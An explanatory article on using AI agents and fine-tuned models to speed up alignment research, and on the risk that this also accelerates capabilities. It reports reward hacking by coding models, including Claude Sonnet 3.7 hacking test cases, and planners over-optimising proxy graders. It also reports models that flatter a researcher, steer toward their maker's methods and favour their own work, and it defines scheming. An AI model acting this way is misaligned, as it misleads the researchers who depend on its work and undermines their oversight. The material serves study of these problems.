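# Using AI systems to speed up alignment research, and the effect on AI capabilities

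## What it means to use AI for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. Since 2022, some alignment researchers have argued that AI systems should do part of their work. AI systems now write code for alignment experiments, check transcripts of other models' behaviour for problems and, in a few studies from 2026, invent and test training methods.

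People want to use AI for alignment research mostly because they worry that safety work won't keep pace with capabilities. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that can do software engineering speeds up the research behind its own successors, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out. Safety research may not speed up with it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a field with far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines fast, plentiful AI labour advancing capabilities while slow, scarce human labour still has to make the results safe. He thinks the humans would probably run out of time unless the safety work turns out to be small or developers hold back.

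*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asks whether AI models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help the people building the next model. An AI system that can design, run and analyse an alignment experiment can very probably do the same for an experiment whose only purpose is a more powerful model. Using AI for alignment research may therefore hasten the danger that the research is meant to prevent.

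### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How much AI can help with alignment research depends on how easily people can tell whether a given task has been done well. A crisp task, such as writing a proof or a piece of working code, is one whose success people can check clearly. A fuzzy task, such as judging what an experiment implies, has no clear criteria for success, and competent people may disagree about whether the result is any good. The distinction goes back to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), treats the distinction as a spectrum and adds that fuzzy tasks are not always hard to judge. For example, people agree on whether a photograph shows a bus, even though the rule for recognising one is hard to write down. The fuzzy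 tasks to worry about are those where people make systematic errors of judgement.

Suppose a team suspects that its model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's stated belief even when that belief is false.

The team first has to find the problem. Counting how often the model gives in on a fixed list of questions is a crisp task, but deciding that this behaviour deserves a search and writing questthat resemble what real users ask are fuzzy ones. AI systems already do a good deal of the work of finding problems. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay of January 2026, Leike describes automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a separate model grades the transcript. He calls it very imperfect but the best measure of alignment his team has.

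Next somebody has to propose a method, perhaps a new set of training examples. At the moment of proposing, the quality of an idea is about as fuzzy as anything in science, and researchers fall back on talk of "taste". But a proposal can turn crisp in hindsight. If the team has a trustworthy score for sycophancy it can simply try the idea and see, and a machine that tries hundreds of ideas may not need much taste. (Anthropic makes this argument about its own automated researchers.)

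Running the experiment is the crispest part of the project, since code either works or crashes. It is also where AI help had advanced furthest by the start of 2026. According to Leike, Claude was then writing almost all of the research code, whereas people had written most of it by hand a year earlier. He also says it could do standard jobs such as evaluations mostly unaided. But Bowkis and colleagues find that even work that looks crisp involves judgement calls throughout, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to present the results.

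Interpreting the outcome is fuzzy again. If the sycophancy score improves, the model may have learned to stick to the truth or to contradict everybody, and the two look alike on a poorly built test. More experiments can help, but someone still has to judge which ones would settle the question.

The last step is to decide whether the system as a whole is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This is the fuzziest task in the project. The decisive test would be to watch the system in a setting where it could do serious harm. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so the team relies on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

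Capabilities research has fewer tasks of this sort. Researchers usually train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and the benchmark measures something fairly close to what the developers want. Leike is less troubled by this contrast than Bowkis and colleagues are. He lists several areas of alignment that already have numerical measures, and says that decisions of taste take up a very small fraction of his team's time. He may well be right about the hours, but taste can still matter to the quality of the research, since one poor choice of what to measure can waste a month of competent experiments.

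Carlsmith divides the work slightly differently, into empirical alignment research, which experiments can correct much as they do in ordinary science, and conceptual alignment research, where the main check is people thinking hard about the argument. The two ways of dividing the work only partly match, since interpreting an experiment is empirical but still fuzzy. He is more hopeful about automating empirical research, and expects large amounts of it to help automate the rest. People also use language models for conceptual work, including in a style of collaboration that its proponents call cyborgism.

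### Models, fine-tuning and agents

The systems doing this work are language models, networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or rewards, and it can take far less computing than the original training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions, with less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

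In some fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it instead makes attempts that are scored, and training shifts it towards whatever scored well. The score can come from human feedback, another AI model or, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, a program that checks the outcome. People are too slow to grade every attempt, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's past comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer.

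A reward model is one kind of proxy reward, an automatic score that is easy to compute and stands in for the judgement we care about. Proxies are prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a failure that generalises widely. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, and Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a marked tendency to hack test cases.

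An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model reads the current state of the task, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, receives the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for days. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction.

The phrase "AI does alignment research" can cover quite different setups. A researcher who asks an ordinary chatbot to find holes in an argument is prompting a general model, which changes the model's instructions but not the model itself. A researcher who trains a model on many examples of good criticism is fine-tuning it for an alignment task, which produces a different model. OpenAI had done something like this by 2022, with a model that wrote critical comments to help people evaluate its summaries. An agent can be built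 on either kind of model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses agents to repair known failures. These agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, supplemented with web search, a shared forum and a separate grading program.

The danger depends partly on which arrangement works best. If a general model with the right tools is enough, alignment researchers and everyone else will get AI assistants as a by-product of capabilities progress. Fine-tuning a model for alignment tasks takes deliberate effort, but the gain might stay mostly within alignment research.

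### Scoring a method

Automated researchers typically work by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a measured score. To say how far up the hill a method got, the studies of 2026 use a ratio, the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

A value of 0 means that the method matched the baseline, 1 means that it reached the ceiling, and a negative value means that it did worse than the baseline. For example, if a model's baseline accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method raises accuracy to 75%, the method has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the share is 15/20, or 0.75.

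The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the baseline and ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the same method's 15-point improvement recovers only 0.375 of the gap. Chance also affects the share more when the gap is narrow. A chance swing of two points in the method's score changes the share by 0.1 when the baseline and ceiling are 20 points apart, but by 0.4 when they are five points apart.

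The studies also use different baselines and ceilings, so a score of 0.5 in one is not equivalent to a 0.5 in the other. In Anthropic's experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. The baseline is the weak model's own performance, the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and the ratio is called "performance gap recovered". Chen and colleagues call their ratio "headroom closed". Their baseline is the target model's performance before the agent trains it, and their ceiling is a perfect score on the benchmark.

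### From a proposal to a programme

Leike set out the basic idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* in the spring of 2022, while he was working on alignment at OpenAI. (In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version worth releasing.) He thought people might never solve alignment for very powerful systems directly, but they might not have to if they could build a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research that would align its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not need the open internet.

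The proposal assumes that recognising a good alignment idea is easier than having one. If so, people can generate a hundred ideas with a model, or a million, and keep the best. Leike defended this assumption by arguing that if people cannot recognise a good proposal, they will not adopt the good proposals of human researchers either. Carlsmith's essay suggests a weakness in this defence. People who assess a colleague's work usually also have reason to believe that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. An early reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, argued that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research by hand, but warned that delegation could fail in many ways. It added that working a great deal on alignment is itself a good way to prepare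 for automating it.

OpenAI made the idea part of its official plan in August 2022. The company would train models with human feedback, train models to help humans evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research. Its own researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. Leike and his co-authors expected that "narrower" systems, with human-level skill only in the relevant fields, would be good enough and easier to align than general ones. They also acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous if it hadn't been properly aligned first, and its help would then come too late.

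OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far and aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. To be able to trust the automated researcher, the team planned to use AI to help grade work too hard for humans to grade alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internals. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

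The four years end in July 2027, but Leike has already left OpenAI. According to a September 2024 *TIME* profile, preserved on the Longterm Wiki, he accused the company of failing to provide the compute his team needed despite the pledge, and went to Anthropic to continue the work. He co-wrote one of the 2026 studies of automated researchers with Wen and colleagues.

### The side effect

Leike raised the main objection himself in 2022. He wrote that a system that speeds up alignment research is plausibly close to one that speeds up AI progress more, because most of the hours in empirical alignment research go to work that looks like ordinary machine-learning research. His answer was that machine-learning research was heading for automation anyway, so an alignment assistant would not change the overall rate of progress. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an early critique on the Effective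 Altruism Forum, quotes his discussion of the problem and calls his response confusing. The response rests on the empirical assumption that the assistant adds nothing to a trend other people were already driving.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika call this kind of side effect a capability externality, meaning an advance in general AI capabilities that results from work meant to improve safety. For example, a team might make a model more truthful largely by making it more accurate, which also makes it more capable. Added capability can help or harm safety, so Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat it as bad in itself. They object that a better safety score reveals little about total risk unless researchers also report the change in general ability. People still argue over the case of training on human feedback, which OpenAI's 2022 plan counted as alignment work.

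Alignment researchers want differential acceleration, which means speeding up safety-relevant work more than the capabilities that create the risk. Handing tasks to AI does not achieve this by itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automation could speed up both kinds of research. Safety research may gain less because it is harder to measure. Tasks with a clear score are the easiest to automate, and capabilities research has more of them.

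## AI as a partner in conceptual work

Some questions in alignment have no metric to optimize and can't be settled by experiment. Examples include whether an AI system that lets people correct it today would also let them correct the successors it designs, and whether a given mathematical definition of deception matches what people mean by the word. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this description. Many problems are only partly conceptual. For example, people have to argue about which properties a voting rule should have, but they can use mathematics to show whether a proposed list of properties contradicts itself.

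A researcher working on a conceptual problem can give a language model her position and ask for the strongest objections. She discards the ones that misread her, then repairs the argument or gives it up. She might also ask the model to turn a loose idea into axioms, or to find out whether somebody has already had the idea under another name. She has no test for whether the revised argument is right, so the value of the exchange is limited by the quality of the objections and by her ability to tell valid ones from merely persuasive ones.

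### What researchers wanted in 2022

A survey that opened in March 2022 asked alignment researchers how they worked and which tools they would like. It drew only 22 responses, about half of them from people who published mainly on the Alignment Forum, so it represents a small part of the field at most. Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, although some spent more than half of it on code. They spent few hours talking to other researchers but ranked it among the most valuable things they did. One respondent thought the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good.

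The survey also described hypothetical tools and asked respondents to assume that they worked. Many strongly favoured an AI version of an alignment researcher they admired that would comment on their drafts. They were less interested in an imitation Alignment Forum with posts and comments by GPT. One respondent liked the idea of a tool that would expand outlines into full posts, but only if it showed where an argument fails and didn't just fill the gaps as persuasively as possible. Overall, these researchers seem to have wanted AI for criticism more than for writing.

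### Cyborgism

In February 2023 a group of alignment researchers proposed a way of working they called cyborgism, in which a human supplies the goals and direction and a base model supplies the raw material. A base model is a language model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given the opening of an essay on deceptive AI, it continues the essay rather than answering or advising, and each run produces a different continuation.

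The group's standard example of a tool was Loom, a program that shows these continuations as a branching tree. The researcher writes an opening, generates several continuations and reads them. She cuts the branches that drift off topic, edits a sentence where a promising one goes wrong, and generates again from there. If a branch stops producing useful ideas, she returns to an earlier fork. Selection alone gives her a surprising amount of control. If she picks one of 12 continuations 20 times in a row, she has chosen among $12^{20}$ possible texts (about $4 \times 10^{21}$).

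The authors distrusted autonomous assistants, largely because of timing. The models of early 2023 were bad at working alone, and the obvious way to make them better assistants was to fix the weaknesses behind this. But a model without those weaknesses would be most of the way to an agent that could act against people's interests. The authors therefore expected really useful assistants to arrive shortly before dangerous ones, leaving little time to benefit from them. They also worried that an agent's preferences, hidden inside a neural network, could influence research unnoticed. In their view, a base model only predicts text, so the human alone directs the research.

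They objected on similar grounds to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a helpful chatbot. A company needs a product that stays on task and doesn't embarrass it, but a researcher looking for a new idea can tolerate a lot of nonsense and may need the variety that comes with it. They argued that training on human feedback narrows the range of text people can get out of a model and makes the model more goal-directed, so that the same acquired preferences shape every idea it gives the researcher.

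They admitted that much of their evidence that cyborgism works was anecdotal. The member who built Loom had worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, and reported that it was still too weak to help much directly with alignment research. The benefit was mostly a better feel for how such models behave. Readers raised other problems, including how to tell whether the person was still in control. One reader who had tried something similar warned about losing sleep and taking the generated characters' words to heart.

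The line between a tool and an agent is also hard to maintain. The authors gave the example of a missile, which becomes much more accurate once it can correct its own course. A research tool likewise becomes more useful with every decision it takes over. A record of a researcher's choices would also make good training data for automating those choices.

AI development has mostly gone the other way since then. By 2026, instruction-tuned agents were running alignment experiments with little supervision, so the claim that language models are poorly suited to autonomous work now looks wrong. The claim about narrowed ideas has not had a comparable test. Testing it would require comparing base and tuned models on the same conceptual problems, with judges who do not know which model wrote each answer.

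### Useful for code, useless for theory

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, reported in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that models helped him less with alignment theory than with code. A model might give him junk code at first, but he could keep pointing out the faults until the program worked. When he asked about alignment theory, he wrote, "I just get garbage." This puzzled him because both tasks turn an informal description into a formal one, either a program or a set of axioms. He thought the difference was partly because alignment theory is harder and has less training data. Another possible explanation, based on his description of the coding sessions, is that writing code is a crisp task and alignment theory is a fuzzy one.

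Demski also found it unhelpful that the models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he proposed and summarised it back to him. Claude also kept bringing up Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, as the answer to whatever alignment problem he raised, sometimes with incoherent arguments. This is a worse problem than bland agreement, because a researcher who knows less than Demski might not notice that a conversation keeps drifting towards the methods of the company that built the model.

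Demski acknowledged that this proved little. He had run no systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3. He also noted that language models help beginners more than experts, so they may have helped him more with programming than with safety research because he was less skilled at programming.

His main proposal was to pair safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them, on any scale from one researcher and one engineer to two whole organisations. He wanted the researchers to have their own approach to alignment, beyond using AI to speed up alignment research. Otherwise, he feared, the plan would be circular, because everyone would be working on speeding up the research and nobody would be doing it. He had the same complaint about OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher.

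Demski also wanted models to behave less like servants and more like collaborators. When his brother told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, it immediately listed generic advice. His brother already had a specific game in mind, and a collaborator would have asked about it. For research, Demski imagined a tool that lets an expert highlight a faulty passage, pick or write a correction, and preview how it would change the model's other answers before accepting it.

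### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody had a good way to score conceptual reasoning, because there were no agreed answers to check against, so Demski could report only an impression. For example, experts still disagree about whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, so an examiner can't mark a model's answer to that question right or wrong.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by rating arguments. They point out that both sides of an unresolved debate often agree on which arguments matter. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob replies that it breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. A reader can judge whether the objection is fair without deciding whether Alice is right. If she has restricted her claim to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant. An argument is easier to judge next to the text it attacks, so their dataset pairs each critique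 with a position text.

For example, one text gives an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is wrong, though it sounds right, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better critique objects that the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9. According to Cooper and colleagues, this was a fairly typical failure, in which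 the model reached a wrong verdict without much thought.

Raters score how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique counts against it, and whether the critique's claims are correct. They also score clarity, irrelevant material and focus on a single issue, then give an overall rating. The separate scores can vary widely between raters even when the overall ratings are close. Four raters scored the strength of a critique of approval voting (in which people vote for as many candidates as they like) from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings all fell between 0.27 and 0.35, because raters who thought the critique stronger tended to think its target less central.

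To test how much the ratings depend on the rater, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Before the discussion, individual raters' scores differed from the group's eventual average by an average of 0.08 to 0.13, while scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favors the humans, because each of them contributed to the group average. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion, and most of the original ones had come from reading a text differently rather than from opposed philosophies.

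The models of 2025 also gained little from "thinking", the long written reasoning that had greatly improved their mathematics and coding. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that it did not carry over to conceptual work.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into an index, with a larger version of this dataset as its main part. Most of the team work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the others at Anthropic. They hope developers will selectively improve conceptual reasoning to help people reduce the risks of AI. But the pseudonymous williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that this would also hasten the arrival of misaligned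 agents.

| Benchmark | Contents | What the model must do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them, 2,140 expert ratings | Rate the arguments as experts do | 60% | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | 567 checked consistency constraints | Give beliefs and preferences that fit together | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 407 multiple-choice questions | Reason correctly about decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

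The LMCA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, explains. It compares a model's overall ratings with the average of the experts' ratings. A model whose ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts' would score 100, even if it were more generous throughout. Human ratings are noisy, so the researchers expect that even a flawless judge would reach only about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is then

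$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91.$$

ACCoRD asks whether a model agrees with itself. Let A be the claim that some AI company will release a model that deceives its own developers, and B the claim that outsiders will expose it. One copy of the model gives a probability for A, and another copy, which has not seen that answer, gives a probability for A and B together. Every case in which both come true is also a case in which A comes true, so the answers must satisfy

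$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Suppose the copies answer 0.30 and 0.36. The probability that A happens without B would then be 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, which is impossible. The examiner can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong without having an opinion about AI companies. Passing the check proves much less, because a model that answered 0.5 to both questions would satisfy this constraint and could still be badly wrong about each. The full dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by models, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked themselves.

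DTBench covers Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, an agent's choice in these problems is evidence about what similar agents will do, as when an AI system deals with copies of itself. The score is based on 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions about a model's attitudes don't count towards it, because experts disagree about what to do in some of these situations. Guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so this part of the index has little room left to show progress.

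As of August 10, 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 (± 2.1) on the full index, where 0 corresponds to guessing. This was about 17 points below the ceiling. Leading models' scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of levelling off, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later. These results predate the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the autumn. The scores don't simply reflect general ability, because Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks, but none was its company's best on this one.

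A model's score on LMCA largely measures its agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so Cooper must have been the only rater for more than half of the arguments. Having one person apply the same rubric almost throughout makes the ratings more uniform, but a model that reasons well will lose points if it reads texts differently from Cooper or has different intuitions. The agreement between raters in the 2025 test is somewhat reassuring, although those raters were mostly colleagues working on the same project, and the researchers acknowledge that others might have disagreed more.

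The earlier dataset had another weakness, which the larger one may share. Arguments written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising who wrote each argument.

### From judging arguments to producing them

On LMCA, the model receives a position and a finished objection, and only has to judge whether the objection succeeds. This leaves out a large part of the work, because a researcher who is stuck needs an objection that nobody has written down yet. Similarly, many people can follow a proof that they would never have found.

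Someone who judges ideas well can still partly make up for a model that rarely produces good ones. Leike's 2022 proposal to generate a hundred ideas and keep the best depends on this, and so does a researcher's work with Loom. If one in a hundred of a model's objections is good, the chance of getting at least one good objection in a hundred is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If only one in ten thousand is good, the chance falls to about 1%, and good judgment can't help when all hundred objections are bad.

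The judge also has to be very accurate. If a batch contains one good objection and 99 bad ones, a judge that passes every good objection and 5% of the bad ones will pass about six, of which five are bad. That may be fine for a researcher who reads all six carefully, but it would be a poor basis for an automated system that builds further work on whatever passes.

LMCA can also be used to test how well models come up with new arguments. One model writes a new argument against a position text, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the human ratings of existing arguments against the same text. Cooper and colleagues find the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index, which currently measures only how well models judge arguments.

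Evidence from outside philosophy suggests that AI systems lag at inventing new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report on agents asked to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The result was measurable, so an agent could at least tell when an idea had failed. However, the test covered only one technique, which was a harder target than most research ideas.

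### Judgement in ordinary research work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from both companies. Graders marked the work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are to work with.

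The kinds of failure matter more here than the averages, since Epoch's staff don't do alignment theory. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. "Cyborgism" would have predicted the reuse of ideas by instruction-tuned models, but Epoch's test can't show whether the tuning caused it. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This bias is a serious fault in a partner meant to help sort good ideas from bad, and a model could have it and still rate other people's arguments well.

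METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had come to a similar view of earlier models. A heading in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote, states that agents "had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". METR found the same agents exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and many approaches are easy to try. Conceptual work meets only the second condition. A model can write a hundred objections in minutes, but Cooper and her fellow raters needed five to 15 minutes to assess even a short one, so an expert would need eight to 25 hours to assess them all.

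## Fine-tuning models for alignment research tasks

A single training run can involve 100,000 attempts. At ten minutes each, an expert would need more than eight years of full-time work to score them all. A cheaper model therefore has to do most of the scoring, and the expert's time is better spent correcting that model.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this on an alignment research task. They collected about 360 project proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers and set 60 aside for testing. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for somebody to follow exactly. The experiment had to take about a week and fit a budget of $30,000 a month. The plan also had to explain why researchers would learn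 the most from this experiment for the time spent.

Because a task like this has no answer key, Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, to grade the plans in place of a human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses, then gave the plan a score from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

### Training against a proxy

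The experiment used a planner (the copy of Haiku in training), a grader (another copy of Haiku) and an expert (Opus). The grader's score was the proxy reward.

1. The planner writes several plans for each proposal, the grader scores them, and training shifts the planner towards the plans that scored above average.
2. Every so often the expert scores a sample of new plans. If its scores have started to fall, the planner has over-optimised, meaning that it now gains points from the grader by getting worse in the expert's eyes.
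3. Training stops, and the expert writes reports on fresh plans from the current planner.
4. The researchers use these reports to update the grader, either by rewriting its instructions or by fine-tuning it.
5. Training continues against the new grader.

The researchers stopped early because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. The fine-tuned grader was robust enough that they skipped the check in step 2 and instead updated the grader at fixed intervals.

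To set an upper bound, Ye and Benton also trained a planner directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 18 points but took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings, which is affordable when Opus does the grading but infeasible with human experts.

| What scored the plans | Share of the gap recovered | Expert gradings |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 100%, by definition | About 100,000 |
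| A plain grader with the expert's instructions | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| A grader with a rubric | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| A fine-tuned grader | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The plain grader did surprisingly well, getting the planner about seven of the possible 18 points without any of the expert's judgements. In a parallel experiment on short stories, the much weaker Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recovered only 8% of the gap this way.

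Rubrics worked less well. Opus compared its own scores for ten plans with the grader's, identified the grader's errors, and wrote marking instructions to correct them. The researchers generated ten such sets of instructions and kept the three that agreed best with the expert. The resulting planner was no better than one trained with the plain grader. Showing the grader examples of expert marking didn't help either. Ye and Benton suspect that a more capable model gains less from marking instructions, presumably because they add little to what it has already learned.

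Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's reports closed the whole gap, but it took many reports. The schedule that needed fewer used 3,000 before the planner's training began and another 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed half an hour per report, the first batch alone would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's full-time work. A large developer could afford that (OpenAI collected far more human feedback for InstructGPT), though few people are qualified to do it. A smaller first batch may not work. In the story experiment, fine-tuning on a small number of reports made the grader agree with the expert less than before, and agreement recovered only with more data and more passes over it.

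### Why the proxy fails when pushed too hard

A grader that agrees with the expert only roughly can still improve the planner for a while. Suppose the planner writes several plans for one proposal. A plan's advantage, $A$, is its score minus the average score of those plans. Training makes each plan more or less likely in proportion to the advantage the grader gives it, so the expert's average score changes by approximately

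$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \times A_{\text{grader}}\right],$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for a plan and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. For example, take two plans that the expert scores 60 and 50 and the grader scores 80 and 70. The grader's advantages are +5 and −5, and the average product is (60 × 5 − 50 × 5)/2 = 25, so the training step helps. If the grader had ranked the plans the other way round, the result would be −25 and the step would do harm. The absolute scores don't matter here, only whether the grader and the expert tend to prefer the same plans.

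Training reduces the agreement between the grader and the expert. At first the plans differ in ways that both notice, such as whether there is a control group. The planner soon learns to get these right. More and more of the remaining differences are ones the grader judges wrongly, and the planner still gets rewarded for them. The plans also become less like the plans the grader has seen. Ye and Benton measured agreement during training and found that it fell, and fell faster with graders that were easier to exploit.

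The formula was too optimistic. In the story experiment, it usually predicted further gains even while the expert's scores were falling. The formula assumes small, smooth changes, so it misses cases where the model starts to ramble, invent things or lose coherence and quality collapses within a few steps. A developer therefore can't rely on it to decide when to stop, and the expert has to look at new work. With rubrics, most of the expert's effort went into such checks and into choosing between graders, and very little into the feedback itself.

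Fresh feedback restores some of the agreement. Ye and Benton trained a new model from scratch with each of the fine-tuned graders from successive rounds of the story experiment. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had only seen stories from the untrained model, did not. The evidence for repeating the loop is weaker in the alignment task, where over-optimisation was more sudden and further updates often failed to bring the grader much closer to the expert. Haiku's success may therefore have come more from the first large batch of reports than from the loop.

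### Why written feedback beats a bare score

A score of 62 indicates that a plan is mediocre, but not whether it lacks a control group, costs too much or addresses an irrelevant question. A grader trained only on scores has to guess the reason, and it may rely on something that tends to accompany good plans, such as length. This works until the planner learns to write longer plans that are no better. A written report identifies the fault, and a grader trained to write such reports has to look for the fault before it gives a score.

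In the story experiment, Ye and Benton directly compared training a grader on the expert's scores alone with training one on full reports. The scores-only grader had as much data as their largest data schedule provided, but the model over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. The grader trained on full reports held up far better and recovered the whole gap. A grader trained only on the written comments, with much less data, worked as well as one trained on the same quantity of full reports. This is encouraging for the use of human experts, who are usually better at explaining what is wrong with a plan than at giving it a precise score.

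These results show that Haiku can learn to write what Opus prefers. Opus and Haiku come from the same company and probably share some blind spots, so a human expert's taste may be harder for Haiku to learn. Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that reads well can still fail for a reason no reader would have spotted. Ye and Benton also tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

### Rubrics from published papers

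Published papers are another, much cheaper source of expert judgement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used a language model to read thousands of machine-learning papers. For each paper, the model wrote down the problem the researchers had faced and a rubric of ten features that a good plan for solving it should have. Another model, Qwen3-30B, then learned to write plans for these problems, while a frozen copy of it marked them. Marking was easier than planning because only the frozen copy had the rubric. A plan earned a point for each rubric item it met, provided the relevant passage also followed all seven general rules, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the fraction of items that earned a point, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words.

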